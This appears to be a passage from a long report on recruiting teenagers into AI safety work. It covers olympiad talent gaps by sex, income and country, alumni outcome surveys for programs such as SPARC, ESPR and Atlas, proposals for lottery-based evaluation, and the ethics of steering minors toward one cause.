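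Research on American elementary schools suggests that parents and teachers overlook many children who would qualify for gifted programs. The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano studied a large Florida school district that had relied on parents and teachers to refer children for testing, and then began testing every second-grader. Many more poor, Black and Hispanic children qualified, even though the district kept its admission standards the same. The bar for a gifted program is far lower than for an olympiad, so testing everyone might have a quite different effect when the search is for one-in-a-thousand ability. But the finding is a good reason to distrust any search that begins by asking adults to recommend students.

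### Family income and schools

Children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. *Who becomes an inventor in America* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) found this by linking patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Differences in early test scores explained little of the gap.

Much of the rest seems to depend on what children see around them. Bell and colleagues found that growing up around inventors made children more likely to become inventors, and that the effect was specific to the type of technology and to the child's sex. Better schools in general wouldn't produce such a specific pattern, so Bell and colleagues think role models or personal networks are a likelier cause. They call the people who never had this exposure "lost Einsteins".

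The ten-to-one ratio is about inventing and may not apply to mathematics contests. But contests also reward knowledge that children rarely pick up in ordinary lessons, and a parent who knows the olympiad system can find the right books and classes years before other families hear of it.

American contest results also vary a great deal between schools. *Heterogeneity in High Math Achievement Across Schools*, Ellison and Swanson's study of more than 2,000 ordinary public high schools, found that demographics strongly predicted how many high scorers a school had. Even so, schools with similar students often had very different results, and a few produced far more high scorers than average. In *Do Schools Matter for High Math Achievement* (2016), Ellison and Swanson concluded that hidden differences between students were not the main reason for these gaps. The same student could therefore be much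 more likely to score high at one school than at another, perhaps because one has a teacher who runs a math team.

### Why so few girls reach the top

In 2025, 69 of the 630 contestants at the IMO were girls, or 11 percent, according to the IMO's *Results*. The highest share on record was 13 percent in 2024, when 81 of 609 contestants were girls. The share has grown slowly since 2001, when the IMO's *Timeline* lists 33 girls among 473 contestants, or 7 percent.

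The gender gap appears well before students reach a national team. Ellison and Swanson followed American students through high school using AMC scores from 1999 to 2007. Girls made up 30.5 percent of the 5,000 highest-scoring ninth-graders, but only 21.8 percent of the 5,000 highest-scoring twelfth-graders. Among the top 50 ninth-graders, only 8.4 percent were girls. The table shows how many girls a camp with 30 places could expect if it picked all its students at random from one of these groups.

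| Group | Share who are girls | Girls in a camp of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Twelfth-graders taking the AMC | 43% | 13 |
| Top 5,000 AMC scorers in ninth grade | 30.5% | 9 |
| Top 5,000 AMC scorers in twelfth grade | 21.8% | 6 or 7 |
| IMO contestants, 2025 | 11% | 3 |
| Top 50 AMC scorers in ninth grade | 8.4% | 2 or 3 |

The cutoff matters more than the age. A camp open to the top 5,000 ninth-graders would have about three times as many girls as one open only to IMO contestants.

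High-scoring girls also came from few schools. In the AMC data, about 20 schools produced as many of the top-scoring girls as all other American high schools combined, while the top boys came from a much wider range of schools. In 2007 and 2008, most of the boys on the American IMO team had no schoolmate who had qualified for the national olympiad, while every girl on the American team for the China Girls' Mathematical Olympiad had at least one. Paul Christiano, later a co-founder of SPARC, was on the 2008 IMO team and had 23 schoolmates with very high AMC scores, but two of his teammates had none.

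One explanation is that talented boys can reach the top mostly on their own, while talented girls more often need a school where it is normal to do advanced mathematics with friends. Few ordinary classes teach at the level these contests require, so a student has to ask for special treatment or study independently. If girls are less inclined to ask, or more put off by being the only girl on a math team, they will fall further behind as the material gets harder. On this view, many ordinary schools have girls who could have reached the top with some encouragement.

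Another explanation is that mathematical ability varies more among boys than among girls. That would explain why boys outnumber girls by more at higher scores. It could also explain why the top-scoring girls are concentrated in a few schools. If fewer girls have extreme ability, those who reach the top will more often have had an excellent school to make up the difference. The contest data fit both explanations, so the concentration of girls in top schools doesn't show which is right.

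Girls who excel at several subjects may also reasonably decide to spend their time on something other than math competitions. Boys outnumbered girls by about two to one among students with perfect math SAT scores, but the numbers were roughly equal for perfect reading scores, and girls were ahead in writing. A girl who skips competitions to pursue other interests might make a very good AI policy researcher, but a search through contest results won't find her.

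Attitudes toward competition could also contribute to the gender gap. In laboratory experiments, men and boys choose to compete more often than equally able women and girls. The AMC results are consistent with this. Boys outnumbered girls by 3.4 to 1 at an AMC score roughly as difficult to reach as a near-perfect math SAT score, compared with about 2 to 1 at that SAT score.

Ellison and Swanson also tested whether girls react more strongly to disappointment than boys, by comparing students who just missed the cutoff for the next exam with those who just made it. Narrowly missing it made boys 3.4 to 3.7 percentage points more likely to drop out of the contest, and girls 4.2 to 5.6 points. The difference between the sexes is small and uncertain, so it can't explain much of the gap. Ellison and Swanson found that the gap widened during high school mainly because fewer girls made the big improvements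 needed to move up the rankings, but this doesn't explain why fewer girls made them.

Comparisons between countries don't settle the argument either. From 1998 to 2008, girls made up 24 percent of the teams from Yugoslavia and its successor, Serbia and Montenegro, while Iran, Japan and Poland sent no girls. Differences this large suggest that culture or schooling matters. But girls were scarce almost everywhere, and chance alone would produce a lot of variation in such small teams.

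A better test would be to offer serious coaching to girls at randomly chosen ordinary schools and see how many reached high scores. A camp that wants more girls could recruit from the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, which began in 2012 with 19 countries and now attracts around 250 contestants from about 60, according to EGMO 2026. That is more than three times as many girls as competed at the 2025 IMO.

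### Six places per country

The IMO allows each country up to six contestants. China and India, where more than a third of the world's people live, can send twelve students between them, the same number as Iceland and Luxembourg. The seventh-best student in China may be stronger than most IMO contestants, but doesn't appear in the results. The rule also helps recruiters, because it brings in students from small countries who might otherwise never meet strong competition.

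Rich countries are heavily overrepresented. Agarwal and Gaule report that high-income countries have about 15 percent of the world's population, but supplied 48 percent of the contestants from 1981 to 2000 and 64 percent of the gold medalists. Relative to population, that is about five times as many contestants and ten times as many golds as the rest of the world. The gap is partly due to the limit of six contestants per country, since many rich countries are small and several of the most populous countries are poorer. The ratios therefore exaggerate how much more often rich countries turn talented children into olympiad-level mathematicians.

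Some students can't compete because their country has no team. IMO (2026) lists Ethiopia, which has well over 100 million people, among four countries sending observers to learn what fielding a team requires. Its students couldn't win medals in Shanghai in July, whatever their ability, although 117 teams and 666 students competed, according to the MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026).

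### The same score, a different career

Even among students who reach the IMO, those from poorer countries are less likely to continue in mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants who had the same score in the same year. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely than those from high-income countries to earn a doctorate in mathematics, and about half as likely to earn one from a top-ten department. They also published 34 percent fewer mathematics papers and received 56 percent fewer citations. The publication gap was about 19 percent for lower-middle-income countries and 8 percent for upper-middle-income ones.

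Students from poorer countries might have trained harder for the contest, so that the same score reflected less underlying ability. They might also have cared less about mathematics itself and entered because a medal could get them into a good university. Agarwal and Gaule mention both possibilities, but they point out that rich countries probably have better training camps and materials, which counts against the first. Poorer countries also tend to have weaker universities, and a graduate whose family needs money may choose a better-paid career over research.

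When Agarwal and Gaule searched for medalists online, those from low-income and lower-middle-income countries were no more likely than others to have taken their talent into another academic field or a visible industry job. The search could have missed good careers that leave few traces on the internet.

Agarwal and colleagues found a smaller gap across five science olympiads. Among the top scorers in 2000, 64 percent of those from high-income countries earned a doctorate in some subject, compared with 53 percent of those from low-income and lower-middle-income countries. These shares are rough because the study followed only one year's contestants. But only about 0.08 percent of Indians earn a doctorate, so an olympiad result is a very strong signal of future research even in countries where fewer contestants go on to do research.

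A funder that looks only at the share of contestants who become researchers would favor those from rich countries, but one that cares about the difference its money makes might prefer those from poor countries, because they face more obstacles that money could remove. If weak universities and lack of money caused the whole 16-point gap in mathematics doctorates, removing those obstacles for 100 contestants would produce about 16 additional doctorates, and fewer if some of the gap reflects ability or preference.

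### Money, visas and where students end up

Contestants' answers suggest that money is a serious obstacle to studying in the United States. *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) reports that about two-thirds of contestants from developing countries wanted to attend an American university as undergraduates, but only a quarter did.

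*Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021), the working-paper version, draws on a 2019 survey answered by 610 former contestants. Asked why they hadn't applied to American universities, 57 percent of those from developing countries said tuition or living costs were very important. Only 11 to 15 percent of respondents, from rich and poor countries alike, said the same of the immigration climate. The survey also offered hypothetical choices, such as Stanford without funding or Boston University with it. Respondents from developing countries were 27 percentage points more likely to take the funded place.

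The survey relied on national olympiad representatives to pass it on, and some didn't, so the respondents may not be typical. It also can't reflect any change in visa rules since 2019. But the answers all support the same conclusion, which fits the fact that American universities are very expensive.

How much moving abroad would help is less certain. In the working paper, medalists who moved to the United States were about four times more productive in mathematics than those who stayed home, after accounting for their IMO scores. Those who moved may have been more ambitious to begin with, or better at research in ways the IMO doesn't measure. The researchers also found current locations for only 55 percent of the medalists and assumed the rest had stayed home. People who publish are easier to find, so this assumption probably exaggerates the difference. The 2023 article estimates that removing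 the barriers could raise the scientific output of future contestants by up to 50 percent, which is best read as an upper limit.

A flight to a camp in California costs far less than four years at an American university, and an eleven-day visit doesn't require a student to emigrate. But students who can't pay for the flight or get a visa in time can't use a free place unless the camp covers travel and starts the visa paperwork early. FABRIC's past camps in Taiwan were much easier for some Asian students to reach than those in England or California.

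A student from a poor country may come home from a camp with new friends and a strong interest in AI safety, but still have no good university to attend. The original $50,000 Atlas scholarship could have helped such a student a lot, whatever one thinks of giving it to well-off fellows. SPARC's help with applications to American universities costs less, but it is much more useful when the university also offers financial aid.

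### What the AI safety programs do about it

The programs have already removed some of these barriers. SPARC and ESPR are free. SPARC also doesn't ask for grades or test scores, so a student from a school without a math team can, at least in principle, apply on equal terms. Leaf and Non-Trivial select partly with puzzle tests, and they teach online, so students don't need visas.

Puzzles seem fairer than medals to students who have never had a coach, though they still reward some kinds of preparation. Unsupervised online tests are getting harder to trust because applicants can ask an AI model for the answers. A short live interview would help, but it would take staff time and could favor confident English speakers.

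The harder problem is that students have to hear about a program before they can apply. Word of mouth, posts on LessWrong and Atlas's paid nominations work best for teenagers who already know the right people or read the right websites. Nominations, like the referrals in Florida, depend on an adult or a friend noticing someone. The four Atlas fellows from one private school in Cambridge may all have been excellent, but hundreds of schools with able students probably never heard of the program.

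The programs have released a few figures on their students' backgrounds, mainly Atlas's count of 18 countries, its poll on college costs, and the share of Leaf students who paid no tuition. These suggest that the programs reach beyond rich families in one or two countries, but they don't include the share of girls or the number of students from low-income countries. A fellow who needs help paying American tuition may still come from a family that is comfortable by most standards.

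The programs would need to compare applications, offers and attendance by country, sex and family income to find out where they lose people. If girls made up 20 percent of a camp's applicants and 20 percent of its students, the camp should change where it advertises. If they made up 40 percent of applicants but 20 percent of students, it should look at its selection process, or ask why girls turned down their places. The camp couldn't tell these two cases apart from attendance figures alone.

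A program could also copy the Florida district and test every student at some ordinary schools. Suppose a test costs $5 per student, and the program wants students who score in the top 1 in 1,000. It would spend about $5,000 for each student it found, roughly the cost of a place at SPARC. For the top 1 in 10,000, it would spend $50,000 each. Schools already have test scores that could serve as a first round, so the program could give its own test only to the top tenth. If those scores missed nobody, the cost would fall to $500 or $5,000 per student found. The first round would miss some talented students with poor school records, so the program should also test a random sample of the rest to estimate how many.

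## Where do participants end up?

Students from the first SPARC camp, in 2012, are now about 30, old enough for their careers to show what the camp led to. But neither SPARC nor any similar program appears to have published a full record of what its former students do. The best evidence is two surveys by the main funder, which covered people it already thought promising. There are also some counts by the programs and a few personal histories.

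### The 2023 survey

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) gives the main published results of Open Philanthropy's survey of 329 people. Respondents could name any kind of influence, including a partner or their own curiosity. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that Bergal's team was funding.

| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
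| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| ESPR | 7 | 2% |
| Global Challenges Project workshops | 7 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

SPARC is not on the published list. The lowest entries have five mentions each, so probably no more than four people named SPARC, unless Bergal's team grouped it with something else.

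Bergal warns that the team found some respondents through capacity-building organizations, and that knowing who was asking may have made people think of programs the foundation funded. The answers also mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, which puts newer programs at a disadvantage. Atlas had run for at most two summers, and MATS has only six mentions, though by 2026 it was one of the team's biggest grantees.

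Because the table counts mentions, it favors influences that reach many people. If ESPR ran every summer with 30 places after its pilot, it had taught about 200 students by the end of 2022, and its seven mentions come to 3.5 percent of them. Nobody knows how many students had taken part in a university group by then. If it was 3,000, the groups' 82 mentions come to 2.7 percent, and if it was 10,000, to 0.8 percent. So ESPR may have influenced a larger share of its students than the groups did, even though the groups have almost twelve times as many mentions. A larger share is to be expected, since ESPR selects students much more carefully and spends far more on each.

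A success rate calculated from the survey would mean little, as Atlas shows. Atlas had 111 fellows in 2022, and six people named it in the survey, so the rate seems to be 5.4 percent. This assumes that all six were 2022 fellows, that the foundation surveyed every 2022 fellow who was likely to work on catastrophic risks because of Atlas, and that none of the six would have chosen such work without Atlas. The table changes one assumption at a time.

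| Assumption | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 6 of 111 | 5.4% |
| Two of the six were staff or instructors | 4 of 111 | 3.6% |
| The six came from both the 2022 and 2023 intakes | 6 of 210 | 2.9% |
| Half of the six would have chosen this work anyway | 3 of 111 | 2.7% |
| The survey reached only a third of the relevant fellows | 18 of 111 | 16% |

Instructors can find jobs through Atlas. While teaching at the fellowship, Aric Floyd met the colleague who later brought him to 80,000 Hours, where he presents videos about AI.

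Even the highest of these rates reflects the fellows' plans more than their careers. They were teenagers when they applied, so very few can have had a full-time job in AI safety by 2023. The survey also doesn't show what the other hundred or so fellows did, or whether Atlas made any of them less interested in AI safety.

### What the 2020 survey found about influences

In the earlier survey, Rose asked 217 people about influences in several ways, and the wording made a large difference to the results. When respondents were first asked to name influences themselves, local and university EA groups came first, or tied for first with 80,000 Hours, after Rose gave more weight to people with more promising careers. When the same people rated a list of 34 influences, the groups fell to fourth or seventh place, depending on the measure. Open Philanthropy rose from 13th or 15th to first or second.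 Rose advised readers to mostly ignore that result, because respondents knew Open Philanthropy was running the survey and may have been crediting it for other programs it funded.

The 2023 figures come from an unprompted question, which makes them more trustworthy than ratings of a list would be. But people are still guessing how their lives would have gone otherwise. In a sample of 50 respondents from 2020, about a fifth contradicted themselves by naming one organization, book or group as a top influence and later ranking a different one above it. Roughly half of the 867 influences people named had no clear connection to EA or related ideas. Many of these, such as a supportive family or a naturally open mind, did not come from any program.

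Rose published only the ten highest scorers on each measure and gave no figure for SPARC or ESPR. CFAR, which ran SPARC at the time, did well on some measures, but Rose attributed this to its main workshops and to programs it ran with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The survey was also too early to test ESPR fairly. After first hearing about the ideas, respondents typically took two to four years to come to the attention of the foundation's advisers, and ESPR's first students were only about 20 to 23 in 2020.

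Respondents could say that a group had helped them slightly (1 point), helped them (3 points) or helped them a lot (10 points), and Rose subtracted points on the same scale if it had hindered them. Open Philanthropy found that university groups received 64 percent of the points given to all groups. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44 percent, or 53 percent after weighting by how promising each respondent's career looked.

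Those four universities had some of the oldest groups, which gave them more time to influence people. The foundation's advisers may also have known more people from famous universities. Rose reports that 44 percent of respondents had been undergraduates at one of 15 top-ranked universities, compared with about 15 percent in the much broader EA Survey. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited, and some said that running it drew them further in. This is good evidence for the value of organizing a group but weaker evidence about the effect of attending one.

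### What the programs have counted

Kairos has traced about 80 people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organizations after attending its programs. It had an AI agent search for everyone in its records, and staff then checked each match and whether they considered the employer committed to AI safety. Kairos calls the figure conservative, which seems fair because the agent probably missed people with little information about themselves online, while staff could remove anyone who was wrongly included.

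Kairos also believes that its programs were the main cause of a large fraction of these careers, but the evidence for this is weaker. One reason it gives is that it focuses on people at an early stage. This is true of its university clubs, but people who apply to SPAR are already looking for an AI safety research project, and Kairos recommends its workshops especially for people who know the subject. It also points out that many of the 80 had been through no other organization's programs, but they might have found another one if Kairos had turned them down. Kairos also surveys participants before and after its programs, which can show whether they changed their plans but not whether they would have done so anyway.

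Kairos hasn't published how many people its staff searched for, so we don't know what share the 80 represent. The share would be 8 percent if staff searched for 1,000 people and under 3 percent if they searched for 3,000. Some of the 80 may not have been students, since some participants have left jobs in other industries.

In their joint report, Non-Trivial and Leaf count about 40 alumni with a role in an EA or AI safety organization. That is about 8 percent of the alumni they traced, but they traced only some of them, and it could be as little as 1.3 percent of the people on Leaf's mailing list. Some of the 40 run student EA groups at universities such as Oxford and Warwick, so the figure isn't a count of jobs.

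More than half of the alumni who reported attending a university were at an Ivy League school or one of the world's top ten. Non-Trivial likewise found that its fellows had better SAT scores and university places than the average high school graduate. This is expected, because Non-Trivial selects students for exceptional ability. Comparing fellows with other applicants who had similar scores would be more useful.

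Leaf has published its failures in more detail than most other programs. Students' longer-term engagement after its 2022 residential program was disappointing. It later arranged online work experience for six students, mostly alumni of the 2023 residential. By May 2024, one placement had clearly succeeded, one had probably been a net negative for the host organization, one had stopped early, one had never begun, and two had only just started. Six placements are too few to judge the idea.

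The camps have published less. SPARC tells applicants that its alumni have become "world-class researchers and leaders of high valuation companies" but gives no numbers. In 2020, Shlegeris wrote in *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* that a decent number of SPARC and ESPR alumni worked directly on the problems effective altruists consider most important. One commenter couldn't think of anyone in Britain or the EU who did so full time, but another replied that at least a couple of people at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research center at Oxford, had been through one of these programs. Todd said that data from SPARC could make him more optimistic about reaching school students, but SPARC doesn't seem to have released any in the six years since.

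Adding the programs' counts together would overstate the total, because several programs can count the same person. Adam Kaufman, for instance, joined the Harvard club's reading group, met Shlegeris at a retreat, and went through MATS before taking a job at Redwood Research. The club, the retreat's organizers and MATS could each truthfully list him as a success.

### Nine people who stayed

Bergal's post also includes the histories of nine people who do work Bergal considers valuable. Bergal says the examples are partly cherry-picked, so they can't show how often the programs succeed. They are more useful for seeing how a program fits into a person's life.

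At least six of the nine were already interested in AI's future, EA or the rationality community before university, usually because of a friend or something they had read. Only one, Neel Nanda, mentions attending a camp for school students. Nanda now leads research at Google DeepMind on how AI models work internally. He found LessWrong and EA at 14 through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and went to the camp, ESPR, at 17 or 18, where he picked up ideas about ambition and clear thinking and met people in the community. At Cambridge he made friends through the EA group, but still expected to go into finance.

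In his second year, Nanda had a call with an adviser at 80,000 Hours, who persuaded him that he could explore AI safety without committing to it for life. The adviser also introduced him to people in the field, some of whom he already knew but hadn't thought to contact. In 2020 he nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but decided to try three AI safety internships instead. He says the first had no useful direct effects. He then got an offer from Anthropic, where he found a mentor and a kind of research that suited him.

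Nanda lists ESPR among his important influences, and it may well have made the later steps more likely. But he knew about LessWrong and EA before he went, and three or four later events could each have sent him into finance. Someone who asked about his career plans when he graduated might have recorded him as a future trader.

Others give very different accounts of how much a program changed for them. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he developed Apollo's research plans and found its first staff. Catherine Brewer, who joined Oxford's EA group and now works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, guesses that having people there who took AI safety seriously brought Brewer's interest forward by about six months, and adds that this led to a summer fellowship. The multiplier argument assumes that a recruiter gains a whole career, and six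 months is an eightieth of a 40-year career. Those six months would matter more if the important work has to happen within a few years.

Participants often mention personal invitations. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, says members of Harvard's club kept reminding him to apply for things and made him feel they believed in him. Max Nadeau went to a workshop through people he had met at college, got an offer there to help teach a course at Redwood Research, and stayed in the San Francisco area for six weeks instead of three days. Kaufman thinks a conversation with Shlegeris at the retreat probably got him his job. These accounts help explain why the clubs value one-to-one contact so highly. They also suggest that the result depends a lot on who takes part, so a new club with the same reading list may not have the same effect.

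Four of the nine do or lead technical research. Most of the others make grants, run training programs or communicate with the public, and two of them, Brewer and Nadeau, work for Coefficient Giving. That is reasonable if the field needs such people, but it makes the gains harder to add up. A recruiter's value comes largely from the people they recruit, so a funder who counts both the recruiter's career and the recruits' careers as full gains counts some of the same work twice.

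### Careers outside AI safety

Many participants end up outside AI safety, and published accounts describe them only briefly. Evan Chen, the former SPARC student, is best known for coaching students for mathematics olympiads. Chen credited the camp with a habit of writing much more and a group of friends who liked to reflect on their own thinking. Those benefits may have spread to Chen's students, but a count of AI safety jobs would not include any of this.

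The trading firms that help pay for SPARC may well have hired some of its alumni, but no camp has published how many of its alumni trade, start companies or stay in mathematics. A trader might do more for AI safety by donating than a mediocre researcher would, or might donate nothing, and you can't tell which from a job title.

Work on making AI more capable is the most awkward outcome for the funders, because it may increase the danger they hope to reduce. Some people in the field reply that safety research is so much smaller that a program can help even if half its recruits go into capability research. Suppose there are 5,000 capability researchers and 500 safety researchers, and a program adds 100 to each. The ratio of capability to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 8.5:1. But if the extra capability researchers also bring dangerous systems closer, the safety researchers have less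 time, which the ratio doesn't reflect. To judge this trade, a program would have to publish how many participants went into each kind of work, and none of the counts above includes those who went into capability research. A program would also have to decide how to classify someone like Wu, who does safety research at a company that builds the most capable models.

Some people reject the ideas or the community. Dave Banerjee left EA but still thought AI safety might be the most important problem, which a form offering only "still involved" and "left" would miss. A former ESPR student commented on Shlegeris's post that the camp had been an incredibly positive experience, but that some others they knew had pretty negative ones, mainly with the rationality side. People who had bad experiences are probably the least likely to answer an alumni survey, so programs may need to offer anonymity or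 ask someone independent to contact them.

Students who enter AI safety also give up the work they would have done in another career. A commenter on Bergal's post asked why someone with long experience in public health should switch to AI, and reported meeting dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to do so. Another replied that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds were now doing exceptional work on AI risk. Both may be right, but the gain from a switch is the value of the new work minus the value of the old. The gain will often be smaller for a student who would have developed vaccines than for one who would have traded options.

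### Measuring the difference a program made

Even small camps could compare applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff, as Thomas-Walters recommends. Suppose a camp compares the last ten students it admitted each year with the ten rejected applicants who came closest to getting in, and that attending raises the share who later work in AI safety from 10 to 30 percent. A simple comparison would need about 62 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect. One camp would need seven summers to reach that number, but SPARC, ESPR and PAIR could reach it in three by pooling their records. They could also start with past applications instead of waiting for new ones.

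This approach works only if staff recorded application scores and followed them. Comparing admitted and rejected applicants can also make a course look better than it is, if being rejected makes people less interested in getting involved. Yale's EA group suspected that this happened with its introductory course.

A lottery helps with both problems. A camp with 60 good finalists for 30 places could admit the ten strongest directly and draw lots among the next 40 for the other 20 places. Only chance would then separate the 20 who got in from the 20 who didn't. The camp could tell those who missed out that they lost a draw, which should hurt less than being judged inferior. After five summers there would be 100 people in each group, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 25 percent. Some of those who lost the draw would find other programs, and the comparison should include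 this because it is part of what would have happened without the camp.

Organizers may not be able to tell which of several near-equal candidates are better, which weakens the objection that a lottery would turn away better students in favor of worse ones. After two years, Yale EA had found no evidence that its time-consuming interview rankings predicted who would stay engaged. It had data only on people it had admitted, whose scores were probably similar, so the rankings might still have been useful for screening out weak applicants. That fall it admitted everyone it interviewed, which would allow a better test. LSE EA, the group at the London School of Economics, found that its scores moderately predicted engagement, but applicants who scored higher for open-mindedness and commitment in their writing engaged less.

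University clubs need a different method, because anyone can come to their open events and members influence their friends. Calaway compared schools and students with different access to adults who could teach advanced mathematics, and found that these mentors made exceptional students much more likely to attend selective universities, earn doctorates and go into research. Clubs also start at some campuses before others, so the AI Safety Seeding Initiative could choose at random which universities to help first, and later compare how many graduates entered the field from those universities and from the ones that had to wait. This would include people who never joined the club but heard about AI risk from a roommate who did.

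The follow-up has to be long, whatever the comparison. Rachel Weinberg, another of Bergal's nine, took a semester off to study AI safety, decided that research wasn't for her, and worked as a web developer for a while. She then founded The Curve, a conference that brings together people who disagree about AI. A survey taken while she was a web developer would have missed this. Ten years would be enough for most school students to finish their degrees and try more than one job. Staff should try to find everyone, including those who ignore emails, and record all kinds of work. Kairos's automated search could make this much cheaper, and would work equally well for rejected applicants who had agreed to it when they applied.

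No AI safety or EA program for students seems to have published a study in which places were offered at random, or a ten-year follow-up of everyone it taught. Leaf's 2023 comparison of participants with narrowly rejected applicants lasted only three months, and the lottery that Cohodes and colleagues studied was for general science programs.

Some programs have paid for outside evaluations instead. Holton and Yagudin's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* covers a program that, despite its name, is for people ready to attempt research. The organizers commissioned the evaluation, and the directors of the evaluators' company, including Yagudin, had attended the program. The evaluators disclosed this and said that Holton had investigated independently. An outside evaluator can count outcomes more honestly, but still needs a comparison group to learn what would have happened without the program.

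A ten-year study that began now would report in 2036, which may be too late for anyone who expects AI to transform the world before then. Looking up alumni of the early camps would be faster. SPARC has taught at most about 450 students since 2012, if every class had 30, and one person spending half an hour on each could look them all up in about six weeks. That would show what share of the older classes went into AI safety. If SPARC still has its old applications and could get permission to use them, it could also look up the students it almost admitted.

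## Is it right to steer minors toward one cause?

A full record of what SPARC's alumni did after the camp wouldn't show whether it had treated them fairly. A camp could turn a third of its students into excellent AI safety researchers by methods no parent would accept. It could also treat every student well without changing anyone's plans.

"Outreach to high schoolers" covers at least four acts: telling a teenager about a problem, arguing that it matters most, offering money or status to those who agree, and asking for a commitment. People who argue about outreach tend to treat these as one thing, but someone can object to one of them without objecting to the others.

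### Four acts

It is wrong for an adult to mislead a 16-year-old about the danger of advanced AI, for instance by presenting one person's estimate as settled. Otherwise, telling the student that some researchers expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe is hard to object to, since newspapers report the same thing every week.

Arguing that AI risk matters *most* is more demanding because it means comparing AI with other causes. A student who has spent ten hours on AI and none on malaria or nuclear war can't assess that comparison, however good the ten hours were. The argument becomes unfair when the student has no real chance to test it or doesn't know that the adult is trying to persuade them. In the discussion of *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, one commenter preferred to give people information that helps them make better decisions "by their own lights". Another thought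 that fussing over words like "convert" would only make people hesitant to do outreach, and proposed laughing at the complaint. But converting students is a different aim from informing them, because an adult who only wants to inform a student has succeeded even if the student chooses an unrelated career.

Money and status give students a reason to agree with a claim whether or not it is true. A $500 scholarship for finishing a research project doesn't create this problem, but an extra $500 for choosing AI as the subject does. Status is harder to control because instructors can confer it without meaning to. For example, if the instructors everyone admires spend dinner with the students who worry about AI, the other students will notice.

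A pledge to donate or a promise to work in the field binds a student who will know much more in five years. The published accounts of SPARC, ESPR and Atlas don't describe anyone asking students for such commitments, but teenagers can make them without being asked. One commenter on the same post imagined them giving away their pocket money, moving country or changing career plans, and expected parents to be angry, perhaps with reason.

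### The right to an open future

In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". Some adult rights, like choosing a religion, mean little to a small child. Feinberg called these "rights-in-trust", because adults hold them for the child until the child can use them. He thought adults could violate such rights in advance. In his example, cutting off an infant's legs would violate the infant's right to walk down the sidewalk.

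Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. Adults have a right to make certain choices for themselves.
2. Nobody else may make those choices for them without a very strong justification.
3. Children who become autonomous adults will have this right.
4. So it will be wrong for others to make those choices for them then.
5. So it is wrong for others to make those choices for them now.

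Millum rejects the last step, arguing that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If a friend lends you a pen today, it doesn't matter that they would refuse tomorrow. A young child has no autonomous decision to respect yet. The example of the legs is also misleading, because the injury would violate the infant's present right not to be harmed and destroy a capacity rather than remove an option.

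Feinberg sometimes wrote as if children should reach adulthood with as many options as possible. In *No right to an open future*, Millum shows how strange this would be with the example of a mother who takes a good job in another city, even though her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. The move closes off some of his options but hardly violates his rights. A right to a reasonable range of options is more plausible, but then we need some other way to decide which options matter. Millum concludes that we can decide this by looking at the child's interests and less controversial rights, without any special right to an open future.

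Millum's most useful point for the camps is about preferences. A camp that persuades a student to care about AI risk changes which option the student wants without removing any. Adults have no right that others leave their preferences alone, since anyone may try to talk them into a religion or a diet, so persuading a child can't violate a right the child will have as an adult. The method can still be wrong. Millum mentions car salespeople whose tricks trigger automatic responses, much like the ones ESPR teaches its students to notice. And a 17-year-old can already reason about many decisions, so manipulating one is wrong at the time, whatever happens later.

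I would add only that a changed preference can lead to a closed option, especially near the end of school.

In a poll of Atlas fellows, one wrote that the award was enough without a full scholarship because they planned to spend only a semester or two in college. Leaving college that early may have been a good decision, but it closes off more careers than most choices people make at 18.

Feinberg accepted a greater loss of future options for children than an AI safety camp is likely to cause. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, notes that Feinberg accepted the ruling even though he objected to any education that fits a child for "only one way of life". Feinberg thought missing two years of school would make little difference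 to the children, while the exemption might be crucial to the sect's survival. Bandman finds this inconsistent and sides with Justice Douglas, who thought the children should have a say.

Eleven days of statistics and game theory limit a student's future far less than two lost years of school, and SPARC's help with college applications opens options. Bandman would replace the right to an open future with a right to develop, which includes care and enlightenment as well as freedom. Under that standard, Shlegeris's worry about teenagers who stop doing mathematics for fun would matter even if they could take it up again at any time.

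### When teaching becomes indoctrination

A critic might instead argue like this:

1. Indoctrinating a student is wrong.
2. Teaching of a certain kind is indoctrination.
3. Programs that steer teenagers toward AI safety teach in that way.
4. So what those programs do is wrong.

Philosophers disagree about what belongs in the second step. In *Indoctrination*, Ranalli (2022) sorts their answers by what the teacher teaches, how they teach it, and the result.

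On the first view, indoctrination means teaching an ideology, a worldview made of connected values and rigid beliefs. Liberal democracy is an ideology by that definition, so ordinary civics lessons would be indoctrination. The view also fits AI risk poorly, because the claim that a technology is dangerous isn't a worldview, although effective altruism comes closer to being one.

On the second view, teachers indoctrinate when they get students to believe something without enabling them to evaluate it. Ranalli notes that indoctrinated people often know the arguments for their beliefs and the standard replies to critics. So even if a camp seems safe from this charge because it teaches probability and encourages argument, a student who can answer every common objection to AI risk may have thought hard about it or may have memorized the answers.

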